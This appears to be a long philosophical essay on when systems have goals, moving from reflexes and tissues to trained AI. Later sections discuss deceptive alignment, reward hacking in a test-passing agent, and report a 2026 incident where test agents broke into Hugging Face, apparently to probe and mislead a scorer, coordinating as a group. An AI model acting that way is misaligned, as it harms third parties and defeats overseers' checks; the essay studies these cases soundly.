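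The intentional stance doesn't always work better on a whole organism. A rat that presses a lever out of habit keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, which a simple rule about levers predicts correctly and an assumption of rationality does not. The rule in the blue-shooting robot's program is also more accurate than "it wants to get rid of blue things", and just as short. The spinal frog is a better candidate than either, because the intentional stance suggests that it will use its other foot after an amputation, although the rule "if one wipe fails, another follows" predicts that too.

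If we follow Dennett, the problem with saying that the knee jerk wants something is that a simpler description does at least as well, not that the claim confuses two levels.

### Bennett's stricter condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, agreed with much of this but thought that Dennett was too generous to simple machines. He proposed a "unity condition", under which a system has a goal G only if the single description "it did what it thought would get it G" covers a range of its behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers.

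Bennett would not attribute goals to a thermostat. We might say that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, thinks that closing its switch will warm the room, and therefore closes the switch. But we could describe exactly the same behaviour by saying that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Bennett thought that in such a case we should accept the mechanical explanation and reject the other as false, because mechanical explanations are based on principles that apply more widely and can be more precise.

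If a more precise physical explanation is available in principle, why should we ever explain behaviour by goals? Bennett (1993) listed four possible answers in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a later reply to Dennett. The first is that physics and chemistry can't explain some human movements, which he said nobody believes any more. The second is that we often don't know the physical explanation. The third is that we need no justification and can look at things however we like. Bennett thought Dennett sometimes relied on our ignorance and often sounded as though no justification was needed. The fourth, Bennett's own answer, is that goals can reveal what otherwise unrelated episodes have in common. An animal may follow a smell, a sound or a movement in the grass, and then run, dig, swim or keep still. If these episodes have in common only that the animal seems to have a way of getting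 food, no mechanical rule will cover them all.

Bennett contrasted two ways of grouping the situations an animal responds to. "A certain smell" groups them by what reaches the senses, while "evidence that food is available" groups them by what they indicate. If a rule based on what reaches the senses was enough to explain the behavior, Bennett used that rule and did not attribute a goal. For example, a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue looks like it is pursuing a goal. But he thought most of us would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we found that a simple connection between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained it all.

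Bennett thought vending machines had even less claim to goals than thermostats. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that starts in a state where it sells a Coke for a dime. If someone puts in a nickel instead, it changes to a second state, in which it will give a Coke for another nickel. Block compared this second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett replied that the machine never does anything because it will bring in a nickel, so it lacks even the bare structure of a goal. A thermostat has that structure because it closes its switch when doing so will warm the room, even though a mechanical rule explains all of its behaviour.

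Dennett also used the example of a vending machine, which its owners move from the United States to Panama. It accepts American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas equally. Dennett said that accepting a quarter-balboa counts as a mistake while the owners want quarters, and that after the move, accepting a quarter does. Bennett answered that the machine is too simple to make mistakes, and that it would be frivolous to save the example by attributing to it the goal of pleasing its owners. The standard for a mistake comes entirely from what the owners want, so crediting the machine with their goal would be a designer-mechanism confusion.

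### Objections, and a comparison with Dennett

The philosopher Donald Davidson understood Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovered how it works. Bennett answered that it depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Dennett's 1971 paper, by contrast, defined an intentional system relative to somebody's strategy for predicting it. A guest who knows nothing about thermostats may find it helpful to think that the one in the hall wants the house to be warm. Bennett would say that the guest is making an excusable mistake.

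Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still catch them on purpose. Bennett found this plausible only if many different clues could trigger that movement, in which case the animal would satisfy his condition. The same answer applies to a patient who can move only her eyelids. If she blinks for a nurse when she is thirsty, in pain or worried about another patient, no single sensation explains all her blinking.

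Dennett and Bennett would probably agree about most of the recurring cases. The knee jerk fails Bennett's condition because one kind of stimulus leads to one kind of movement, and the blue-shooting robot fails too. A rat that looks for food in many ways passes. But the condition applies to a range of behaviour, which can include habits, so passing doesn't show that every lever press is goal-directed. The spinal frog is harder to classify. Bennett treated situations as one kind if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, and the frog's wipe seems to consist of a few standard pulses with adjustable strengths and timing. The frog can also use its second leg, which adds some variety. Bennett allowed for cases where talk of goals is "permissible but not very good", and the frog may be one of these.

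Wei Dai's robot, which has a crude model of the world, is a problem for Bennett. It has a represented goal, but it behaves just like Alexander's robot, and by Bennett's standard the rule that covers this behaviour should replace the goal in explaining it. He could answer that little is lost by not attributing a goal to such a crude machine. Still, the example suggests that varied behaviour is good evidence of a goal but isn't what having a goal consists of.

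Bennett's condition also suggests that a person's protective reflexes, taken together, might show a faint version of a goal that none of them has separately. People blink when something approaches their eyes, cough when something enters the windpipe, and pull a hand away from something painful. The stimuli and movements differ, but these responses all protect the body, and this is not a coincidence if selection kept them for that reason. Bennett allowed that an animal with a large and entirely fixed repertoire could count as having a goal, provided that its evolution explained why all the mechanisms served the same end. In the case of reflexes, the goal would belong to the person, or at least to the body. This supports the view that goals belong to whole organisms, without relying on the claim that it makes no sense to attribute one to a part. The support is weak, because a few reflexes are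 far from the thousands of mechanisms that Bennett had in mind, and he offered his condition as necessary for having a goal, not sufficient.

### Tadpoles, flatworms and goals below the brain

If variety matters more than size, some parts of an organism might count as having goals even if reflexes don't. Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin argued for this in their essay *Cognition all the way down* (2020). They complained that biologists describe cells as seeking and deciding but then dismiss this as a metaphor. They compared this caution to behaviourism, which discouraged psychologists from explaining behaviour by beliefs and hopes. They wanted biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones".

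In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they rank agents by the scale of their goals. A single cell keeps its own condition steady, so its goals are about as large as the cell, while tissues, brains and swarms can pursue bigger ones. They also limit what they attribute to cells. *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a short notice of the essay, quotes their comparison of cells to "idiot savants" that have no insight into their own talents.

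Levin described his main evidence in an interview by Melanie Challenger (2023), also called *Cognition all the way down*. When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move to new places. Levin's group tested whether the genes specify a fixed movement for each organ. They made "Picasso tadpoles" with scrambled faces, for example with the nostrils on the back of the head. Fixed movements should have produced scrambled frogs, but the organs took unusual routes and formed largely normal frogs. Levin takes the face's cells to be pursuing a goal together, because they reach the same result from different starting points.

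His second example is a flatworm that can regrow parts of its body. If an experimenter cuts off the head and tail, the middle piece grows a new head and tail in the right places. Levin's group found a pattern of voltages across the worm's cells that influences how many heads it grows, and changed the pattern with drugs. The intact worm barely changed, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads. When they later cut the two-headed worms, the pieces grew two heads again, although nobody had altered their genes. Levin concludes that the voltages represent a body that the worm doesn't yet have.

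These results are strong evidence against a fixed sequence of movements, and they show that changing one pattern can redirect a great deal of complicated growth. Levin says his group doesn't know how to build a second head, but the worm's cells do. This is close to what happens when somebody turns the dial on a thermostat and the heater warms the room. Levin calls the voltage pattern a set point, which is another name for a reference value. Like the voltage pattern, a dial set to 20 degrees in a cold room stands for something that isn't yet true. So the flatworm gives us good reason to speak of a reference value, but less reason to say that the tissue intends to grow a head.

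Levin also argues that the tissue must know what a correct flatworm looks like, because otherwise it couldn't stop growing at the right time. This seems too strong, since growth might stop because a finished head sends out a signal that prevents nearby cells from making another. Whether the tissue passes Bennett's condition depends on such details. The goal adds little to the explanation if a single local rule explains how every scrambled face sorts itself out, but much more if the cells divide, move and die in different combinations and only the finished face explains what these have in common.

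The experiments don't test whether the cells value the result, or whether they would stop if it became harmful. We would not expect tissue that was trying to help the worm to grow a second head. By Dickinson's two criteria, we still have no reason to say that the tissue acts for an outcome.

### Levin's later work and his critics

Levin has since tried to make the idea easier to measure. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he follows William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and places all systems on a continuum of autonomy. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a related idea from Levin and Davies, a spectrum of "persuadability" that runs from systems that somebody has to control in detail to systems that need only a general instruction. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring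 cognition by how efficiently a living system searches a space of possible solutions.

Measurement would make the debate depend less on intuition. But James's definition already mentions a goal, and a search is efficient only relative to a target. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is very efficient at reaching the bottom. So we have to decide what the target is, and whether it counts as a goal, before we can use these measures to assess how well a system pursues it.

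In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) propose judging claims about goals by whether experiments can test them and whether they lead to new discoveries, not by how philosophers use words. This is a sensible way to choose a research method. Experimenters found the two-headed worms, for example, by looking for something that stored the target of regrowth. But an idea can lead to discoveries without being literally true. Chemists may get good results by thinking about what an electron "wants" to do.

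Readers raised similar doubts in the comments on *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the 2020 essay. One complained that Levin and Dennett never defined "goal". Another defined a goal as a tendency to move a system or its surroundings towards a particular state that isn't an equilibrium, and accepted that whirlpools have goals by this definition. But he said that the goal of making toast belongs to the toaster's maker, not the toaster. The blogger thought that a robot vacuum cleaner heading for its charger was different, because it starts the action itself. The blogger also asked what biologists lose by occasionally adding that they are speaking metaphorically. Levin's best answer is probably that people who assume a metaphor is empty won't look for the mechanism that makes it apt.

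Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more cautious position. They offer grounds for deciding which biological systems are candidates for having goals, and ask separately whether explaining those systems by goals is useful. Such explanations can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step accounts, and can suggest how something might function, but they may leave things out. This trade-off is close to the one Dennett described, and whether a goal-based explanation is useful can vary from one kind of cell or tissue to another.

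The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defines agency more strictly, as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own (quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2026). The article uses the example of a hare that must decide whether to run, hide or fight. Its genes may make it cautious, but they don't determine whether it darts left or right, which depends on what it has learned and what is happening around it. Treating the hare as an agent might therefore help us predict where it will go, while treating its genes as agents won't help much.

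### Goals that conflict

If tissues have goals, the animal can still have goals of its own. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cells as still acting on their own goals while the larger system constrains and combines what they do. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) asks how a single individual can arise from parts that are themselves competent.

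By Dennett's test, goals at two levels can both be real if each lets us predict something the other doesn't. Suppose a football team is trying to protect a lead, while its striker wants to impress a scout from another club. The team's goal predicts where most of the players will stand, and the striker's goal predicts that he will shoot when he should pass. The two goals conflict, but we can attribute both without contradiction because one belongs to the team and the other to the striker.

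The woman with the hot dish is a different case. There is a conflict in her arm, but explaining it requires attributing a goal to only one side. Someone who holds a heavy door open is in conflict with the spring that closes it, and we can explain this without saying that the spring wants anything.

Levin's altered flatworm comes closer to having goals at two levels. Before anyone cuts it, the worm has one head and seems to live normally, but its voltage pattern is set for two heads. If the worm's goal is, say, to find food, and its tissue's goal is to grow two heads, these goals differ. But it isn't clear that they conflict, since the worm presumably has no preference about how many heads it has.

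Conflict between parts can also benefit the whole. Dennett told Challenger that living things commonly control themselves through opposing processes. Levin added that an embryo's organs compete for resources, which helps make development robust. So competition among an organism's parts doesn't show that the organism has no goal of its own.

We also should not invent a second goal whenever a part seems to act independently. Dennett described picking blueberries while having a conversation, and watching his hands choose the right ones as if they belonged to someone else. We don't need to say that his hands wanted ripe berries, because "Dennett wants ripe berries" already predicts what they did. It also predicts that they would stop if he heard that somebody had sprayed the field with poison.

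### Whether attributed goals are real

The usual objection to this approach is that it makes goals depend on the observer, and Dennett's early definition of an intentional system invites that objection. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stich points out that the definition covers any object whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it is rational, whether or not it really has beliefs. A reflex might then have a goal while it puzzled the person watching it, but lose that goal once a physiologist explained the circuit.

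Dennett replied that observers choose which patterns to use but don't create them. The dots in his picture allow a shorter description even if nobody notices it. He compared the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers a detailed system of patterns. He observed that people have become rich by selling astrological predictions, but not by betting on them. By contrast, predictions based on what people want and believe succeed much more often than they would by chance.

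The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of beings who could predict us from physics alone and would have no use for the intentional stance. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett answered that an alien who could calculate every physical cause would still miss something real if it never noticed the higher-level patterns. He gave the example of a restaurant sign offering a free lunch, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and whose meaning matters more than the colour of its letters. The alien could predict each person's movements, but it might not see why signs with different shapes and the same meaning have the same effect.

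This answers the charge that goals are merely projections, but Dennett also made a concession that many realists would reject. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they attribute different beliefs and desires to her and sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. When they disagree, each is sometimes right, and neither can find a way to improve. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. In his view, both patterns exist in her behaviour, and the choice between them is practical.

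It is hard to know how often this happens. One more observation will often favour one of the interpretations, and for a simple reflex the design stance is so accurate that rival interpretations hardly matter. But because it could happen, it is unclear how much of a realist Dennett was. Millhouse (2021) also finds this unclear, and proposes a stricter standard based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to do the interpreting. This would rule out goals that somebody can find in a reflex only with a very elaborate interpretation. Bennett thought Dennett should stop using the word "stance", because it made him sound less of a realist than he was.

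A harder problem is that quite different processes can produce nearly the same pattern. Dennett showed this with stripes of dots, and said that it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and use the simplest description. This is often a mistake when we attribute goals. Before a devaluation test, a rat that presses a lever for food and a rat that presses it out of habit may have identical records, and "it wants a pellet" summarises both. Dennett could include the test in the data, and the goal would then fit only the rat that presses for food. But we would have to know which further tests to include, and we can't learn that from the length of a description.

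## Whose objective a trained machine has

Lever presses alone may not show whether a rat is working for a pellet. Engineers have more evidence about a trained machine, because they know what they trained it to do, can run it again from the same starting point, and can read every number inside it. People who agree on all these facts still disagree about what a chatbot or a software agent is trying to do, often because they look for its objective in different places.

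### Seven places to look

Suppose a company wants an AI agent that repairs the software of online shops. It starts with a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It then trains the network further on broken programs, with a higher score when more of a program's automated tests pass. The finished product combines this network with tools for editing files and a notebook that the network can reread. A customer asks it to repair a checkout page that charges people twice, and it deletes the test that detects double charging. There are at least seven places to look for its objective:

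1. The developers' intention. They wanted checkouts that work.
2. The training objective, which is the quantity that a training procedure increases or decreases while it adjusts a network. Here it is the share of tests that pass.
3. A mechanism inside the network. Some pattern of activity might track whether the tests are about to pass, and make edits more likely when they would help.
4. The network as a whole. The same network can write a sonnet or a legal letter, so an objective of its own should also influence what it writes when it isn't repairing anything.
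5. The character it presents in text. The replies read like those of a careful engineer, who writes, "I want your customers to pay only once."
6. The agent made of network, tools and memory. Its notebook contains the line "get every test to pass". If somebody erases that line, the agent may start doing something else, although the network is the same as before.
7. A group of agents. Perhaps one copy writes tests, another edits the code, and a third approves the changes. Together they might leave the shop with fewer tests every week, without any of them aiming at that.

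It would be a designer-mechanism confusion to conclude that the agent wants working checkouts because the developers wanted them, or that it wants tests to pass because training rewarded passing tests. The second case is the same confusion because training is the process that made the network.

People can confuse a whole with its parts because the mechanism is part of the network, the network is part of the agent, and the agent is part of the group. For example, they might attribute the line in the notebook to the network, or the group's drift towards fewer tests to each of its members.

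The engineer in the text fits neither label well, because the character isn't part of the network in the way a muscle is part of an arm, and didn't build it either. Attributing the engineer's wishes to the network is more like attributing Macbeth's ambition to Shakespeare. The gap between the developers' intention and the training objective results from the company choosing a poor measure of what it wanted, not from a confusion about the machine.

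A network may have the same goal as its developers, but to show that it does, we would need evidence about the network, not just about the developers.

### Why a training objective need not become a goal

A very small machine shows why training towards an objective doesn't automatically produce a system that pursues it. The machine multiplies its input by an adjustable number, w. For the input 2, the correct output is 6, and the training procedure reduces the squared error:

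(6 − 2w)²

If w starts at 1, the squared error is 16. The procedure raises w until it reaches 3, where the error is 0, and then stops. The finished machine multiplies by 3. Nothing in it stands for the squared error, and nobody needs to calculate that error again. If the engineers had reduced the size of the error instead of its square, they would have built the same machine, so you can't tell from the finished machine which objective they used.

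A large network could still contain something that works like an objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues called the objective used in training the "base objective". If the trained model itself searches through possible outputs and ranks them by some standard, that standard is its "mesa-objective". The two can differ, much as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

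Hubinger and his colleagues didn't think every trained system has a mesa-objective. They noted that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A network could likewise score well without searching, by using a collection of responses it learned in training. Their greatest worry was a model that had a different objective, understood that it was in training, and behaved well so that the training wouldn't change it. That would resemble Alexander's Robot-1, which protects its goal from a hacker.

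The best-known early experiments on learned targets used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agents did this less often when some of the training levels had the coin elsewhere.

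The result shows that a system can keep its abilities in a new situation but use them for something its trainers didn't intend. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward favoured neither. As with Wright's plankton, the CoinRun agent's function (reaching the coin) differs from its endpoint (the end of the level).

It is less clear that the agent represents the end of the level as an outcome. It may have learned only to move right whenever the way is clear, a rule nearly as simple as the blue-shooting robot's. Its skill with obstacles shows that it can do more than press one button, but not that it compares possible results. The experiment is better evidence that training can fail to produce the intended behavior than that the agent has a mesa-objective.

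### Butlin on when learning produces goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) tries to explain when training gives a machine goals of its own. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. Dretske would say that a bird acts when it eats red pellets if some state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of that correlation.

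Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets all of them. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs because of that correlation. But AlexNet only classifies pictures, and it would be odd to say it pursues anything.

AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct answer and the network's answer has no effect on which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs affect the situations it meets later. To do well, it must often take actions that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible.

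Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and after each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

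Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but lets the player open a door, which scores 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction changes an estimate by half the error. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10, so the value of opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of picking up the key rises to 2.25, which gives the system a reason of sorts to pick up keys even though they score nothing.

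Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to select some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to their consequences and that works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a series of steps. DQN meets this condition, and so does a program that learns a table of what each action leads to and looks several moves ahead. A program that plans a route on a map its programmer supplied doesn't meet it, because it has learned nothing. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't meet it either, because its choices never change the situation it faces next.

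This gives Butlin a way to separate functions from goals. Training preserves some connections in a network because of what they did, and he thinks this gives them functions, much as selection gives a heart the function of pumping. But a heart has no goal, because on his account goals belong to whole systems, since it is the whole system that interacts with its surroundings over many steps. Unlike the whole-organism argument, this reasoning doesn't depend on which things have beliefs. It also implies that a reflex that evolution fixed in place would have a function but no goal.

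A difficulty for Butlin's view is that two machines can behave identically although only one has a goal. Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. Butlin accepts that only the original would be an agent, because he thinks agency depends on a system's history. This seems right if we want to know what standard the machine's outputs should meet, but it is less helpful for predicting what the machine will do next, since the copy will do the same thing.

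Butlin also says his account isn't meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. DQN relies on stored values, so it could pass his test and still fail an outcome devaluation test.

Butlin's account also leaves it uncertain which goal a machine has. The CoinRun agent learned from rewards over many steps, so it counts as an agent. When it runs past the coin, it is failing if its goal is whatever earned the reward, but succeeding if its goal is what it now reliably brings about. Butlin's emphasis on history favours defining the goal by past rewards, but someone who has to predict where the agent will run will prefer to define it by current behaviour.

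For Butlin, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its predictions during training had no effect on the text that came next. When people use such a model to write, each new word becomes part of its input, but the model never learned to choose words for their effect on later ones. Reinforcement learning over many steps could change this. If the shop-repair agent's rewards depended on whether the tests passed after a long series of edits, it would have learned to make some edits because of what they led to. By Butlin's standard it would then have a goal, though that goal would probably be to pass the tests rather than to make the checkout work.

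### Shanahan on language models as role-players

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, place apparent goals in the character. They describe a basic language model as a way of calculating

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next word, given the words so far. A program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. To make a chatbot, developers can put a short script in front of the user's message, describing a helpful assistant and giving some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script in a way that fits its training texts. On this view, the assistant is a part that the model plays.

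Shanahan and his colleagues think the comparison with an actor needs correcting, since an actor usually learns one part in advance. They compare the model to someone improvising, and illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user has the last reply generated again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. It never settled on an object, and Shanahan and his colleagues say it never settles on a single character either. Several characters remain possible, and the conversation gradually rules some out.

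Shanahan and colleagues distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the model together with the program that picks the words. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions". They explain a chatbot's threats to a user by noting that the training texts include many stories about an AI that attacks people to protect itself, and that the right conversation can lead a model to continue such a story. They disagree with people who think such threats reveal what the model is really like, because in their view it has no true character of its own.

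The game of twenty questions supports only part of this. It shows that the chatbot hadn't settled on an object, but the chatbot could still have had some other aim. A person could also make up answers as she went along while trying hard to win. Shanahan and colleagues also mention that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden note. The agent made of the network and its notes would then have settled on an object, even though the network alone had not.

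They also concede that the difference between playing a character who acts for itself and really acting for oneself "starts to look a little moot" once a model can send emails. If a chatbot plays a vengeful employee and deletes a company's files, the files are gone whether or not the chatbot was really acting for itself. But the difference still matters for prediction, because a new prompt may replace the vengeful employee with a friendly one, whereas an objective of the network itself should persist across characters.

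### Whether later training changes the role

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models that had not been through reinforcement learning, but most current assistants have had a great deal of later training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the role-play view still explains much of their behavior. A model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They therefore recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology roughly as we would about a person's.

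They are less sure that the character accounts for everything. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Persona selection model*, leaves open whether later training also gives a model agency that doesn't depend on any character, and goals beyond producing plausible text. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes the extreme version, called the masked shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On that view, the network has its own purposes and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Hubinger and his colleagues had a similar worry about models that behave well only to avoid being changed.

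Other replies question the sharp line between the character and the simulator. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* discusses an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which the model continued a text outside the Assistant's own turn. On one reading, the Assistant's preferences still steered the text. Dumas compares this to a story in which a character writes in a magic book that controls the plot. The model's next words depend on all the text so far, so what the character writes can affect the rest of the story. If this reading is right, the network can act on the Assistant's preferences even when it isn't speaking as the Assistant.

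A comment on the forum version of *The persona selection model* describes how the line between actor and character could disappear. A base model infers from each text who its author is likely to be. Further training might fix that inference, so that the model always writes as one particular assistant. *On the functional self of LLMs* proposes research on whether something like this already happens, and whether models develop a lasting character with its own values and perhaps goals. Comparing a model to an actor becomes less useful if the model can write as only one character.

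Recent experiments show that people can change the role by altering the network's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in that activity associated with behaving like an assistant. Experimenters gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the role of an engineer and asked whether it was a large language model. It normally answered that it was both a language model and an engineer. When they pushed its activity away from the assistant end of the direction, it answered that it was not a language model. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* adds that limiting movement away from the assistant end can prevent some harmful responses.

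*Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a similar effect from a single internal feature in Gemma, an open model from Google. When the experimenters strengthened the feature, the model said it couldn't give its name when asked, and it described Lyra, an elven archivist it was supposed to play, as somebody else. When they turned the feature the other way, it gave its name as Gemma, and it answered as Lyra when it was supposed to play her.

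These experiments are better evidence than the model's description of itself, because the experimenters changed the mechanism and saw the character change. But they mostly show what selects a character, not what the character or the network is trying to achieve. A mechanism can select a character without having that character's aims, just as a radio dial can select a play.

The same character may depend on somewhat different mechanisms in different languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds the Assistant's direction in each language by taking the difference between a model's average activity as the Assistant and its average activity in five very different roles. A similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average similarity to the English direction was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training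 text but 0.713 for those with little. Some of the gap may come from the model's weaker ability in those languages. Still, someone who found a helpful assistant's goal in the English direction couldn't assume that the same direction carries it in every language.

### The motive in METR's report

The question of whose objective a trained machine has became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information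 about how the test's automated scorer worked.

The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. METR had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour. The systems found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for around 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR thought the two motives were often hard to separate, and it didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. So the figures favour METR's account, but they don't show that OpenAI's first account was simply wrong.

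METR's account also explains why the agents acted as they did even though they had already worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would accept. Theft doesn't explain this, since more answers would have been of little use to them. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI hadn't included such a check. Their conduct therefore makes more sense in light of that belief than in light of the facts.

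An agent's written reasoning can at least influence its action, because it comes first and becomes part of the text that the network uses to produce the action. People, as Alexander argued, may produce a reason only after they have chosen. METR noticed that the agents wanted to mislead the scorer about their actions but seemed not to care whether it saw their reasoning. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning for show, though it doesn't prove that each stated reason was the one they acted on.

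The motive plainly wasn't OpenAI's. The agents had instructions to solve each task in one intended way, and OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. Inferring their motive from what training probably rewarded would be another designer-mechanism confusion. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for satisfying a scorer, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the report. METR's evidence was also text, so it can't be used to locate the motive in a mechanism inside the network.

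It is almost as hard to attribute the motive to the network as a whole. About 95% of the agents ran on the same research model, so finding the same motive in 97 of 100 agents is more like asking one person the same question many times than like finding it in 97 people. Many of the agents had also read the same messages from one another. To show that the network had a lasting interest in scorers, we would want to see that interest in quite different tasks, but METR didn't investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

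One agent decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the forum copy of the report, a reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour and remember it. But that agent probably ran on the same network as most of those that joined the attack. If so, it acted differently because of what it had read and written so far, or by chance, and the network deserves at least as much blame for the attack as credit for the refusal.

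The evidence best supports attributing the motive to the individual agent, meaning one run of the network with its task, its tools and the text it had accumulated. The motive explains why an agent with an impossible task, a false belief about the scorer and messages from other agents would join in. Someone who accepts the role-play view could say that the motive belongs to a character instead. An agent that writes about its "peers" and about sacrificing itself for the "collective" may be continuing a familiar kind of story, and the transcripts don't rule this out. But both descriptions predict much the same behaviour, so the role-play view would only change who has the motive.

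The group is a more serious rival. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something, and some shared what they knew before their runs ended. If we say that the group was trying to find a general way past the scorer, we can predict that the work would continue after a particular agent stopped, which we couldn't predict from that agent's motive alone. But not every member need share the group's goal. Only 21 of the 100 agents were classified as wanting to help others or strengthen the group, while 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour. A researcher also told METR that training had taught agents to work together in some situations. So some of what looks like devotion to the group may have been obedience to requests.

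An experiment like outcome devaluation could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could put new copies of an agent in the same position, tell half of them everything about the scorer, and give the other half the solutions to their tasks. If METR is right about the main motive, the copies that were told about the scorer should be less likely to join the attack. METR couldn't try this with the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. The incident came close to such a test when the attack failed to produce useful information about the scorer and the agents' activity fell. But many of the runs ended at about the same time, so we can't tell how many agents stopped because they had lost their reason to continue.

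## Measuring goals in machines

METR had to infer the agents' motive from what they wrote, and its classifications were open to doubt. Other researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a calculation. They record what a system does, sometimes after changing its surroundings, and compute how well a goal explains that behaviour. The result depends on what they compare the goal with, so the blue-shooting robot can score well on one test and badly on another.

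### A goal or a rule

Dennett held that we should treat something as a rational agent if doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a comparison between two kinds of model. A device model is a rule that assigns an output to each input. An agent model assumes that the system has a goal and usually chooses one of the best actions for reaching it, with occasional mistakes. To compare them, we need a record of the system's inputs and outputs, a set of possible rules and a set of possible goals. We also need to know how actions affect the surroundings, or how the agent thinks they do, to work out which actions are best for each goal.

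Suppose the agent models together give the recorded actions a probability of A, and the device models give them a probability of D. If we have no preference at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

A/(A + D)

Orseau and colleagues compared agent models with device models of a triangle that moved around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each agent model assumed that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Each device model predicted the triangle's next move from its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models gave its route a probability about 940 times as high as the device models did, so it was almost certainly an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because it was hard to reach that balloon by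 following any simple rule. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device models gave its route a much higher probability than the agent models did.

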